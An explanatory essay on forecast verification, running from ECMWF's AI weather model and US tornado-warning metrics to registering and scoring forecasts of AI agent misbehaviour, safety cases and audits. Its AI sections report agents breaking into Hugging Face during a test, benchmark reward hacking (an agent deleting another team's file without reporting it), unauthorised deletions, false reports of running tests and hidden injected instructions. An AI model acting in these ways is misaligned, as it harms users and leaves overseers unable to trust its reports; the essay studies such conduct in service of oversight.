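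When ECMWF upgrades a model, it publishes a scorecard, a grid of coloured boxes showing where the new version does better or worse. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for the second version of its AI model covers forecasts from January to March 2026 for 11 regions, at ten intervals up to ten days ahead, against both analyses and observations. A frame marks each difference that is significant with 95 per cent confidence. One variable and one score give 110 boxes, and five or six of these could be framed by chance even if the two versions were equally good, so a consistent pattern across many boxes is better evidence than any single box.

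ECMWF calculates these statistics and presents them to its Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the member states. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that in October 2025 the committee welcomed several improvements but noted that other centres were ahead for some surface forecasts, especially of rain in the next few days. The committee relies largely on ECMWF's figures, so its review is not an independent measurement. But the member states' weather services use the forecasts every day and have good reason to complain if they get worse.

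### Targets for US tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service has published targets for its tornado warnings. On average, warnings should cover at least 72 per cent of the time a tornado spends on the ground and arrive at least 13 minutes ahead. No more than 71 per cent of warnings should be false alarms. The service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to Graham (2026), so the false-alarm target would have allowed about 2,140 false alarms.

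The service's local offices issue the warnings and survey the damage afterwards. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* explains that the outcomes come from these surveys and from volunteer spotters. The service then calculates how well the warnings matched the outcomes. An office that searched harder for damage in places it had warned would improve its own scores.

In 2023 the government's inspector general for the service hired an outside research institute to check the work. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the results through 2022 from individual warnings and tornadoes. The service met its false-alarm target in 9 of 12 years but missed the other two targets every year since 2011.

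They also found that the service had described its lead time wrongly since the 2008 fiscal year. The service publicly defined lead time as the time between the warning and the start of the tornado, but it calculated a lead time for every minute of the tornado's life and averaged them. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. The lead time was zero by the public definition but 2.65 minutes by the service's calculation, because people in the path of the later stages did get some notice. Both measures are reasonable, but publishing one under the other's name made the service's average look 0.85 minutes, or 12 per cent, better.

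The calculated lead time also depends on how long the tornado lasts, with every extra minute adding half a minute to the average if the warning comes before the tornado forms. Weak tornadoes make up 97 per cent of the total, so the overall average hides the results for the strongest tornadoes, for which the service has met its target since 2008.

The targets also conflict. After a series of deadly tornadoes in 2011, the service missed more tornadoes and gave less notice, while false alarms fell slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research consistent with the explanation that forecasters were trying to reduce false alarms after those tornadoes and so waited for stronger evidence before issuing a warning.

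Nobody lost the right to issue warnings because of these results. The inspector general asked for an action plan within 60 days, and the service's parent agency accepted five of the six recommendations in full and the other in part. One recommendation concerned new methods. Ten tornado research projects had moved into daily use since 2020, but the service had not measured whether any of them improved its warnings.

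This evaluation was more independent than WMO's exchange or ECMWF's annual review because outsiders recalculated the scores, but they relied on the service's own record of which tornadoes had occurred. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that anyone who provides forecasts has an incentive to overrate them. Objective scores do not remove this incentive, since the provider can still choose the variables and periods that make its forecasts look best.

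### AIFS from trial to daily use

ECMWF's main model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates future weather from the laws of physics. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned from decades of analyses how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. The AIFS has no equations of motion that a meteorologist could read and check, so the case for using it had to rest mainly on the quality of its forecasts.

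In 2023, ECMWF began running AI models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu alongside the IFS. To choose the first operational version of AIFS, its developers trained several low-resolution versions that took little compute, then retrained the most promising at higher resolution. They compared these candidates with the previous AIFS and with the IFS, according to slides from GEWEX (2026), an international research project on water and energy. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* reports that building some physical limits into the model substantially improved its forecasts of rain and snow.

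AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025, "side by side" with the IFS, as ECMWF (2025) announced. It uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. On 1 July ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather. Haiden and Chevallier's review and the report by Haiden and colleagues give these comparisons:

| Forecast | AIFS compared with the IFS |
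|---|---|
| Most variables, several days ahead | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain and snow, several days ahead | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day |
| Large-scale flow (single forecast) | Ahead by about a third of a day |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Smaller errors |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Larger errors, with storms too weak |

A lead of a third of a day means that AIFS is about as accurate at five and a third days as the IFS is at five. The ensemble version was better in some respects, but ECMWF found that it was worse at predicting temperature high in the atmosphere.

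The lead also tends to shrink unless ECMWF retrains the model on recent data. In 2025 the advisory committee noted that AIFS, like several other AI models, had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. A more serious problem appeared when ECMWF prepared an upgrade of the IFS. AIFS starts each forecast from the IFS analysis, which the upgrade changed. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the unchanged AIFS then made errors up to 20 per cent larger in temperatures near the ground.

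The developers had five months of trial data from the new analysis. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* explains that using only these data in the final stage of training either overfitted the model or taught it too little. Mixing them with data from the current system worked better, and removed the loss of forecast skill except for a small effect in the Arctic. Both upgrades went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The old AIFS had performed well with one kind of input, but tests before the change showed that it performed less well with another. A developer that gives a coding agent new tools or new standing instructions should likewise not expect the agent's past performance to carry over.

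### Why a good score can produce a smooth forecast

In January 2025, AIFS predicted the position of Storm Éowyn's strongest winds two days ahead better than the physics-based IFS did. But *Machine Learning in NWP* (Magnusson, 2025) showed that the winds in the AIFS forecast reached only 33 metres per second, compared with 46 in the IFS forecast. The force of wind on a building rises with the square of the wind's speed, so the AIFS forecast implied only about half the force. Magnusson, who evaluates forecasts at ECMWF, also showed clouds that were too smooth, square patterns that do not occur in nature, and snow where there should have been none. ECMWF lists such faults on a public page, as it does for the IFS.

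Many AI weather models produce weak, smooth forecasts partly because they were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 40 metres per second to one of two towns and 10 to the other, with each town equally likely to be hit harder. A forecaster who picks a town is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 30 in both places, so the average squared error is 450. A forecaster who says 25 for both towns is always wrong by 15, so the average is 225. The second forecast has half the squared error, but it describes weather that cannot happen and warns neither town of winds of 40 metres per second.

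The same thing happens across a whole map. Let forecasts and outcomes be departures from the long-run average, with standard deviations *s* and σ and correlation *r*. If neither has any bias, the mean squared error is:

s² + σ² − 2rsσ

Mean squared error is lowest when s = rσ, where s is the standard deviation of the forecasts, σ is that of the observed weather, and r is the correlation between the two. The forecasts with the lowest error therefore vary less than the weather does. With a correlation of 0.6, their mean squared error is 0.64σ². Forecasts with the same correlation that vary as much as the weather have an error of 0.80σ², which is 25 per cent higher. Correlation falls as forecasters look further ahead, so a model trained to minimise mean squared error produces smoother forecasts for each later day.

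Training an ensemble on the CRPS avoids much of this smoothing, because the model can put the storm over one town in half its forecasts and over the other in the rest. The AIFS ensemble was trained this way, and Bröcker and colleagues report that newer ensemble models smooth very little.

Meteorologists used to calculate scores after making a forecast, but many AI models are now trained using those scores, so the choice of score affects how the model forecasts. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others to forecasts with too much rain. More than 200 experts discussed this problem in October 2025 at a workshop held by the Joint Working Group and another WMO group. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) summarises their warning.

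Training on the score can also make a comparison unfair. An AI model that learned to minimise squared error has an advantage when evaluators rank models by squared error, because the developers of a physics-based model cannot train it in that way. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose a remedy:

1. Take each model's forecasts and the weather that followed.
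2. Convert each forecast into a set of probabilities, choosing those that give the best average CRPS. A higher forecast may never lead to lower probabilities of high values.
3. Compare the models by that average CRPS.

A simulation produced four sets of forecasts from identical information. Their root mean squared errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but all four scored 3.52 on the new measure. On real weather data, GraphCast still beat ECMWF's physics-based model on this measure, so its advantage did not come only from being trained on the score used to judge it.

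However, the new measure does not detect errors that the conversion corrects. Halving every wind speed in a model's forecasts, for example, would not change its result. The measure shows how much information a forecast contains, but someone who read the uncorrected forecast for Storm Éowyn would still have underestimated the wind.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Meteorologists call an event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but has never appeared in the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such events artificially in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, after removing every moment when a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger existed anywhere. They then tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category, from 2018 to 2023.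 For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, or on data with the same number of moments removed at random.

All these versions forecast ordinary weather around the world and the storms' paths about equally well. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast one. In its forecasts, storms strengthened until they were about as strong as those in its training data, and then almost stopped strengthening. If a storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, the model predicted it would weaken. Nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable. Average scores could not have revealed the problem, since they were nearly the same for all the versions.

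Encouragingly, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model still had some success forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in the other ocean. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because they form differently.

Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy:

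g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, *V* the wind speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *f* a term for the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second in the tropics requires the surface to rise by about 5 metres for every kilometre outwards. FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Even the version trained on all the storms did not satisfy it, though it predicted their strength fairly well, so the missing balance cannot by itself explain why the other version did so badly.

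The study tested only one model, and later work on extremes has given mixed results. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes one study that found AI models worse than physics-based ones at predicting record heat, cold and wind, and another that found them slightly better for the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a version of Gneiting and colleagues' measure focused on extremes. GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed for record-breaking events.

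The strongest reply, from October 2026, is *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land. The AI ensembles were better in every region and at every forecast range, and missed fewer records. Wessel and colleagues attribute many of the earlier findings to comparisons of single forecasts that estimate different quantities. A single AI forecast is often close to an average of the possible outcomes, while a single physics-based forecast is one of those outcomes, so the AI forecast usually looks too mild in an extreme event.

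This is good evidence that AI models can predict record heat, but it does not settle the question about cyclones. A record in one place may resemble ordinary heat in another, just as Atlantic storms resembled Pacific ones, whereas Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of storm from the training data worldwide.

### Testing for realism

The workshop led to a plan for a joint test of AI and physics-based models, the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project. It will use one global dataset and examine extremes, tropical cyclones and physical consistency as well as the usual scores. The organisers will give particular attention to regions that global studies often neglect, including Africa, South Asia and South America. They also want to avoid testing models on data used to train them. They planned to start publishing results in June 2026.

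A contest to forecast future weather prevents teams from training on the test data, because that weather has not happened yet. In ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, teams submit forecasts every week for the weeks ahead, and the organisers score them afterwards and publish the rankings. According to ECMWF, 42 teams took part in the first competitive year.

Ben-Bouallègue (2026), who works at ECMWF, argues in *What is a realistic forecast?* that forecasts need a separate kind of test as well as scores, and distinguishes three meanings of realism. *Functional realism* is how close forecasts are to what happened on each occasion, which ordinary scores measure. *Structural realism* means that forecasts have the same statistical character as the weather, such as the same share of strong winds. *Physical realism* means that a forecast is possible under the laws of nature.

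A forecast with more realistic structure can get a worse squared-error score, as the formula above shows. Ben-Bouallègue would test physical realism by *falsification*, in which an evaluator rejects a forecast that breaks an established law, without waiting to see what the weather does. Some AI models also produce "hallucinations", features that look statistically plausible but an expert would recognise as wrong. Scores seldom reveal these, so someone has to look at individual forecasts.

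The second version of AIFS supports this argument. It represents rising and sinking air in the tropics much more realistically than the first version, but Clare and colleagues say the improvement did not lead directly to better scores. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have had little reason to make the change. It is less clear how much physical realism a forecast needs. Ben-Bouallègue points out that physics-based models produce artefacts too, and that researchers still disagree about whether physical realism can be measured with a number.

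### Accepting a system on its record

ECMWF's decision is a precedent for relying on a system that nobody can derive from theory. The centre had run AI models beside the IFS for more than a year and could compare forecasts from both with the same weather. It also had decades of scores for the IFS, so it knew how good a new model had to be.

But ECMWF does not rely entirely on AIFS. It still runs the IFS, whose analysis AIFS needs to start each forecast. When the two models disagree about a storm, forecasters can see this and decide what to tell the public. A coding agent, by contrast, may delete a file before anyone can review the decision, and there is usually no second agent whose different choice would have alerted the user.

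An AI model's record is also a weaker guide to unusual conditions than the IFS's record. Bröcker and colleagues point out that a physics-based model obeys certain balances because its designers built them in, so if it breaks one, there is a mistake that engineers can look for. An AI model has at best learned the same behaviour from data, so seeing it in one case gives less reason to expect it in the next. They also note that most evaluations have covered only one or a few years, which is short compared with the slower changes of the atmosphere. Language models also learn their good behaviour from data, and developers replace them far more often.

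Falsification may transfer to AI agents more easily than the scores do. Some claims an agent makes can be ruled out from the record of its actions, though no law of nature determines whether its advice is harmful. If an agent reports that it ran a test and the log contains no such command, the report is false, whatever the agent's average score. A developer could check every session for such contradictions without waiting for a user to discover the harm.

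## Deciding on release and keeping an independent record

An AI developer has to decide on release every time it finishes a model, whereas ECMWF rarely has to decide whether to accept a new kind of forecasting system. A verified forecast can inform the release decision once people have worked out how much harm a failure would do and what it would take to prevent one.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when a forecast justifies a precaution. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits the model behind it to work from 1952 and 1977. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution, *L* the loss it would avoid and *p* the probability of the event. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens, and someone who doesn't can expect to lose *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when:

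pL > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose a developer could spend another month repairing its coding agent. The delay would cost £2 million in lost sales and prevent a failure that would cost £500 million. The threshold probability of failure above which the developer should delay is therefore 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4 per cent. If the forecast probability is 1 per cent, the expected loss from releasing the agent unrepaired is £5 million, so the developer should delay. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is only £500,000, and it should release.

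The calculation includes only the loss that the delay would avoid. If a month's work would halve the risk, the avoidable loss is £250 million and the threshold rises to 0.8 per cent.

For failures that are bound to happen sometimes, the developer can apply the same rule to a rate. Suppose users run 10 million sessions in the month, and each unauthorised deletion costs a user £500 on average. The delay is worthwhile if the deletion rate is above:

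2,000,000 ÷ (10,000,000 × 500) = 0.0004, or 40 per 100,000 sessions

The forecast registered on 20 January, of 2 to 6 deletions per 100,000 sessions, is well below this.

### Allowing for past errors

The rule gives good decisions only if the probabilities are about right. If some of the developer's past forecasts were up to five times too low, a forecast of 0.1 per cent could mean a true risk of 0.5 per cent, which is above the threshold. A cautious developer would divide the threshold by five and delay whenever the forecast was above 0.08 per cent.

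The lower threshold will also delay some models needlessly. If nine in ten forecasts of 0.1 per cent are correct and the tenth is five times too low, models with that forecast carry an average risk of 0.14 per cent, and a developer who wanted only to minimise its average loss would release the model. If the forecasts were *always* five times too low, the developer should multiply them by five.

OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low. Basing the adjustment on that error would require a threshold of about 0.02 per cent.

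No developer has a record long enough to check probabilities this small. By the rule of three, a developer would need 750 releases without a £500 million failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per release is below 0.4 per cent, and 3,750 to show that it is below 0.08 per cent. The developer therefore has to assume that its errors in forecasting common misbehaviour are a guide to its errors in forecasting disasters, and nobody has tested that assumption.

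### What a forecast is worth to different users

The cost-loss rule can also show how much money a set of forecasts saves. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a model for predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, gives the average expense for someone who acts on its forecasts:

expense = [C × (hits + false alarms) + L × misses] ÷ number of cases

Suppose a developer issues 100 small updates in a year, and 10 of them contain a fault that would cost £200,000 if released. Extra testing costs £20,000 per update and always finds the fault. Without forecasts, the developer could test every update or none, and either choice would cost £2 million. Now suppose a forecaster flags 20 updates, including 8 of the 10 faulty ones, and the developer tests only those. The total falls to £800,000, with £400,000 spent on tests and £400,000 lost to the two missed faults. Perfect forecasts would reduce it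 to £200,000. The forecaster has achieved two-thirds of the possible saving, a fraction that meteorologists call *relative economic value*.

A hospital that uses the same agent might lose £2 million from each fault. If it tested only the 20 flagged updates, it would lose £4.4 million, more than twice the cost of testing all 100. Its threshold is 1 per cent, whereas the developer's is 10 per cent. The developer should therefore publish its probabilities, not just a list of the updates it considers risky, so that the hospital can apply its own threshold.

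According to *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023), a forecast is worth most to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. The developer is one of these users, since its ratio and the base rate are both 10 per cent. For users with a much lower ratio, it is hard for a forecast to improve on taking the precaution every time. A Brier skill score can hide this difference in value between users, because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

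### Where the rule breaks down

The cost-loss rule treats a 0.1 per cent chance of losing £500 million as equal to a certain loss of £500,000. A company that the larger loss would bankrupt may reasonably consider the first option worse. Hydrologists who study river forecasts have criticised the rule for this reason, for example in Laugesen (2023) and *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, looks beyond the average loss to how forecasts can reduce the largest total losses.

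Irreversible harm is a more serious difficulty. A developer can release a delayed model next month, but it cannot reverse a death or the theft of a model. It should therefore look for cheap ways to learn more before release. Suppose the risk of a fault is 0.3 per cent, just below the threshold, and a £200,000 trial would certainly reveal it. Immediate release has an expected loss of £1.5 million, and delay costs £2 million. Running the trial, and delaying only if it reveals the fault, costs about £206,000 on average, which is much less than either.

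If the possible loss is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero and the rule justifies nearly any precaution. BCcampus' *Module 4*, a Canadian teaching text on risk, describes the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that extreme climate change raises this problem. Analysts must then either endorse unlimited spending or leave the worst outcomes out of the calculation.

*New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (University of Hamburg, 2026) describes how Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz separate climate damages that economists can price from those that call for a precautionary limit. Similarly, a developer could apply the cost-loss rule to lost files, and a regulator could set a fixed limit on the risk of mass deaths, though somebody would still have to choose that limit.

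The rule also gives the wrong answer when whoever decides doesn't bear the whole loss. If the developer would pay only £50 million of the £500 million, its own threshold is 4 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent it would release the agent, saving £2 million against an expected loss of £500,000, while everyone else's expected loss would be £4.5 million. Courts can correct this by making the developer liable, but a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. The American judge Learned Hand used the same inequality to define negligence, with the victim's loss as *L*.

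Finally, people disagree about how bad some losses are. If one group values the harm from a failure at £50 million and another at £5 billion, their thresholds are 4 and 0.04 per cent. Both would delay if the forecast were 10 per cent, and both would release if it were 0.01 per cent. If it were 1 per cent, they would disagree about whether to release, even if both knew the forecast was perfectly calibrated.

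### Safety cases

Since no developer has a record of 750 releases, its estimate of the risk of disaster has to rest largely on argument. Safety engineers set out such arguments in safety cases, which the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. A safety case for the coding agent might contain these claims:

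| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The agent makes 2 to 6 unauthorised deletions per 100,000 sessions | Score the forecast |
| No deletion in a protected folder gets past the permission check | Formal verification |
| Customers can restore 98 per cent of deleted files within a day | Forecast the results of practice restorations and score them |
| The agent behaves the same when no monitor is running | Limited tests and judgement |
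| The agent has no other way to cause a disaster | Judgement |

An argument about disasters depends mostly on the last two claims, but they are the hardest to score. Even years without a disaster would not establish the last claim, though a single disaster would refute it.

Critics use the term "paper safety" for badly written safety cases that merely approve a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI could have the same fault. They cite one published example whose authors claimed that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks and gave evidence, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

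Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its risks throughout its design, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to start before training and continue until the model is withdrawn.

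This criticism applies to forecast verification too. A good forecasting record shows that the developer can predict how its model behaves, not that the developer built it carefully. But engineers know much more about designing safe engines than anyone knows about designing safe language models, so AI developers will have to rely more on tests and records for now.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different objection. He argues that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence throughout development. Developers could partly meet Greenblatt's objection by attaching a registered forecast to every claim that allows one, because a developer who argued persuasively for false claims would then get poor scores.

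### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Probabilistic risk assessment* breaks a disaster down into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Engineers developed it for the Apollo space programme and nuclear power, among other fields. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapted it for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025).

As an invented example, suppose the coding agent tries to delete all of a company's files once in every 10 million sessions, or about 12 times a year. The permission check fails to stop one attempt in 10, and the backups fail one time in 50. The expected number of disasters per year is:

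12 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.024

If each version of the agent is in use for a month, the risk per version is about 0.2 per cent, below the 0.4 per cent threshold.

The calculation treats the failures as independent. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases where the check fails, it does so because the agent has obtained an administrator's password, which also lets it delete the backups. The expected number of disasters is then:

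1.2 × 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.14

This is six times as high. The risk per version is now about 1.2 per cent, and the developer should delay.

The developer could forecast and score how often the agent attempts such deletions, how often the check fails in tests and how often the backups fail. It has to rely more on judgement to decide whether these failures are independent and whether it has missed another way the disaster could happen. Errors in the three numbers also multiply, so if each is ten times too low, the estimated chance of disaster is 1,000 times too low.

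For rare events with little data, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. This avoids false precision, but the developer may still not know whether to release if the band includes the 0.4 per cent threshold, as a band from 0.1 to 1 per cent does. Assessors could give a probability to each band, so that at least their estimates for the more common steps could be scored.

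A more basic criticism is that the method suits machines with separate parts. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators and transformers to estimate the reliability of a power network, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an AI system can discover ways to fail that its assessors did not list. They compare such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Assessors who use the method search more systematically for paths to harm and write down their assumptions, but they cannot guarantee that they have found every path.

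### Who could keep the record

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing how to audit AI companies' claims about risk before there is much to audit. Companies do not usually make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or falsify. Behaviour forecasts would be claims of this kind, but someone would have to record them and check them against the outcomes.

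The developer has the best data, since it holds the records of what users asked and how the model replied. It can also delay a release without anyone's permission. The drawback is that it decides what to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the company's own use of the models, their dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, under headings that OpenAI chose. The company has published only a rough comparison between some of its July forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol and what happened.

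Outside auditors are more independent, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Typical length and access | Rough cost | What it can still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; queries to the model, with some private information | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
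| 2, moderate | Months; logs, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on computer hardware, and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

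Checking a behaviour forecast would probably require at least level 2, where auditors repeat some of the developer's internal tests, look for selective reporting and confirm that the model they examined is the one in public use. A developer could still leave the worst sessions out of the records it provided, and auditors could not expect to catch such deliberate concealment below level 3. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

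They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the model, its safeguards or its use changes enough to undermine those conclusions. This suits forecasts well because a registered forecast already lists the conditions it covers.

Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, a paid auditor may hope that a favourable report will bring more work. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. AI has few big developers and a small pool of experts, so it may be hard for auditors to stay below that level. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, states in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees. These were unconditional personal donations, not fees, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

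Outside investigators learned a great deal about a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents, but only because the company cooperated. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and a researcher from another organisation then spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact the report. It also invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

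Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for their income. Britain's AISI, which is part of a ministry, tested GPT-6.2 Astra and two earlier OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. It published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator, and this kind of test doesn't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Official measurements also have errors. AISI describes its figures for cheating in tests as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases, and NIST gives a similar warning about its own review of cheating.

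The European Commission has the most power to act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, it could use these powers to obtain usage records, though it would have to protect trade secrets in anything it published.

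The Act does not ensure that anyone outside the company investigates a failure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that the rules did not require an independent investigation. California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

| Record keeper | Access to usage data | Freedom to publish | Power to act |
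|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Full, but with a reason to be selective | Can delay or withdraw its model |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually limited by contract | Can refuse to endorse a claim |
| AISI | Mainly its own tests | Publishes reports on its tests | Can advise and warn |
| European Commission | Can demand information | Must protect trade secrets | Can restrict models and fine companies |

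Only the developer has the full data. It can also publish freely and delay its own model's release, but it has a stake in the result, so it makes sense to divide the work. The developer could count the outcomes, an auditor could recount a sample, and a public registry could publish both figures without its staff needing to see any private conversations.

### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that needs no cooperation from developers. It contains reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete a task. It averages the share of runs in which an agent cheats over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents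 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that an agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan has published cheating rates for 20 models, including:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
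| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate could be close to Sol's or to Neon's. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against hidden instructions that attackers place in material an agent reads.

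These rates are measurements from Gray Swan's own tests, not forecasts. They do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use, where most tasks may offer less opportunity. A customer can use them to choose between Astra and Grok 4.7, but not to predict that Astra will cheat in 0.8 per cent of next month's sessions.

Gray Swan could easily add forecasts to its tests. It keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Before testing a new model, it could ask the developer to register a forecast of the cheating rate, then compare that forecast's accuracy with that of a baseline forecast that the rate will be the same as the previous model's. This would be close to Chan's prediction evaluation, and the result would be available in days. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, so another organisation should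 hold the forecasts.

Other public records list failures but not how many sessions went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them alone. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents of misbehaviour that users reported, 121 of them severe. Forecasters can still use such a list to choose behaviours to forecast.

Researchers who called in 2026 for a public science of model behaviour want evaluators to publish recorded behaviour from realistic simulations and the graders' instructions, as well as the scores. Anyone could then look for misbehaviour the original team missed or show that a grader was wrong. They also want to rerun the same simulations on each new model, so that results stay comparable. Some scenarios would have to stay private, or developers could train their models to pass them.

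### One release cycle

The institutions for a full forecasting cycle do not exist yet. For version 3 of the coding agent, one could work like this:

1. **December: an outside panel sets the terms.** A regulator appoints the panel, which includes people who represent users. It chooses the behaviours to forecast, tries out the definitions on old cases and sets the thresholds for a pause. For unauthorised deletions, it divides the cost-loss threshold of 40 per 100,000 by five, to allow for past errors, and gets 8. It also lists events that require a pause even if they happen only once, such as an agent deleting a customer's backups.
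2. **By 20 January: the developer registers its forecasts.** It replays past sessions with version 3 and submits its forecasts, graders, baselines and scoring rule to a public registry. It also submits a safety case for failures too rare to count, with separate forecasts for any steps that can be scored.
3. **By 24 January: an auditor checks the evidence.** The auditor repeats some of the simulations, has people check the grader's work and confirms that the model tested is the one the developer will release. The registry pays the auditor from a fee that every developer contributes to.
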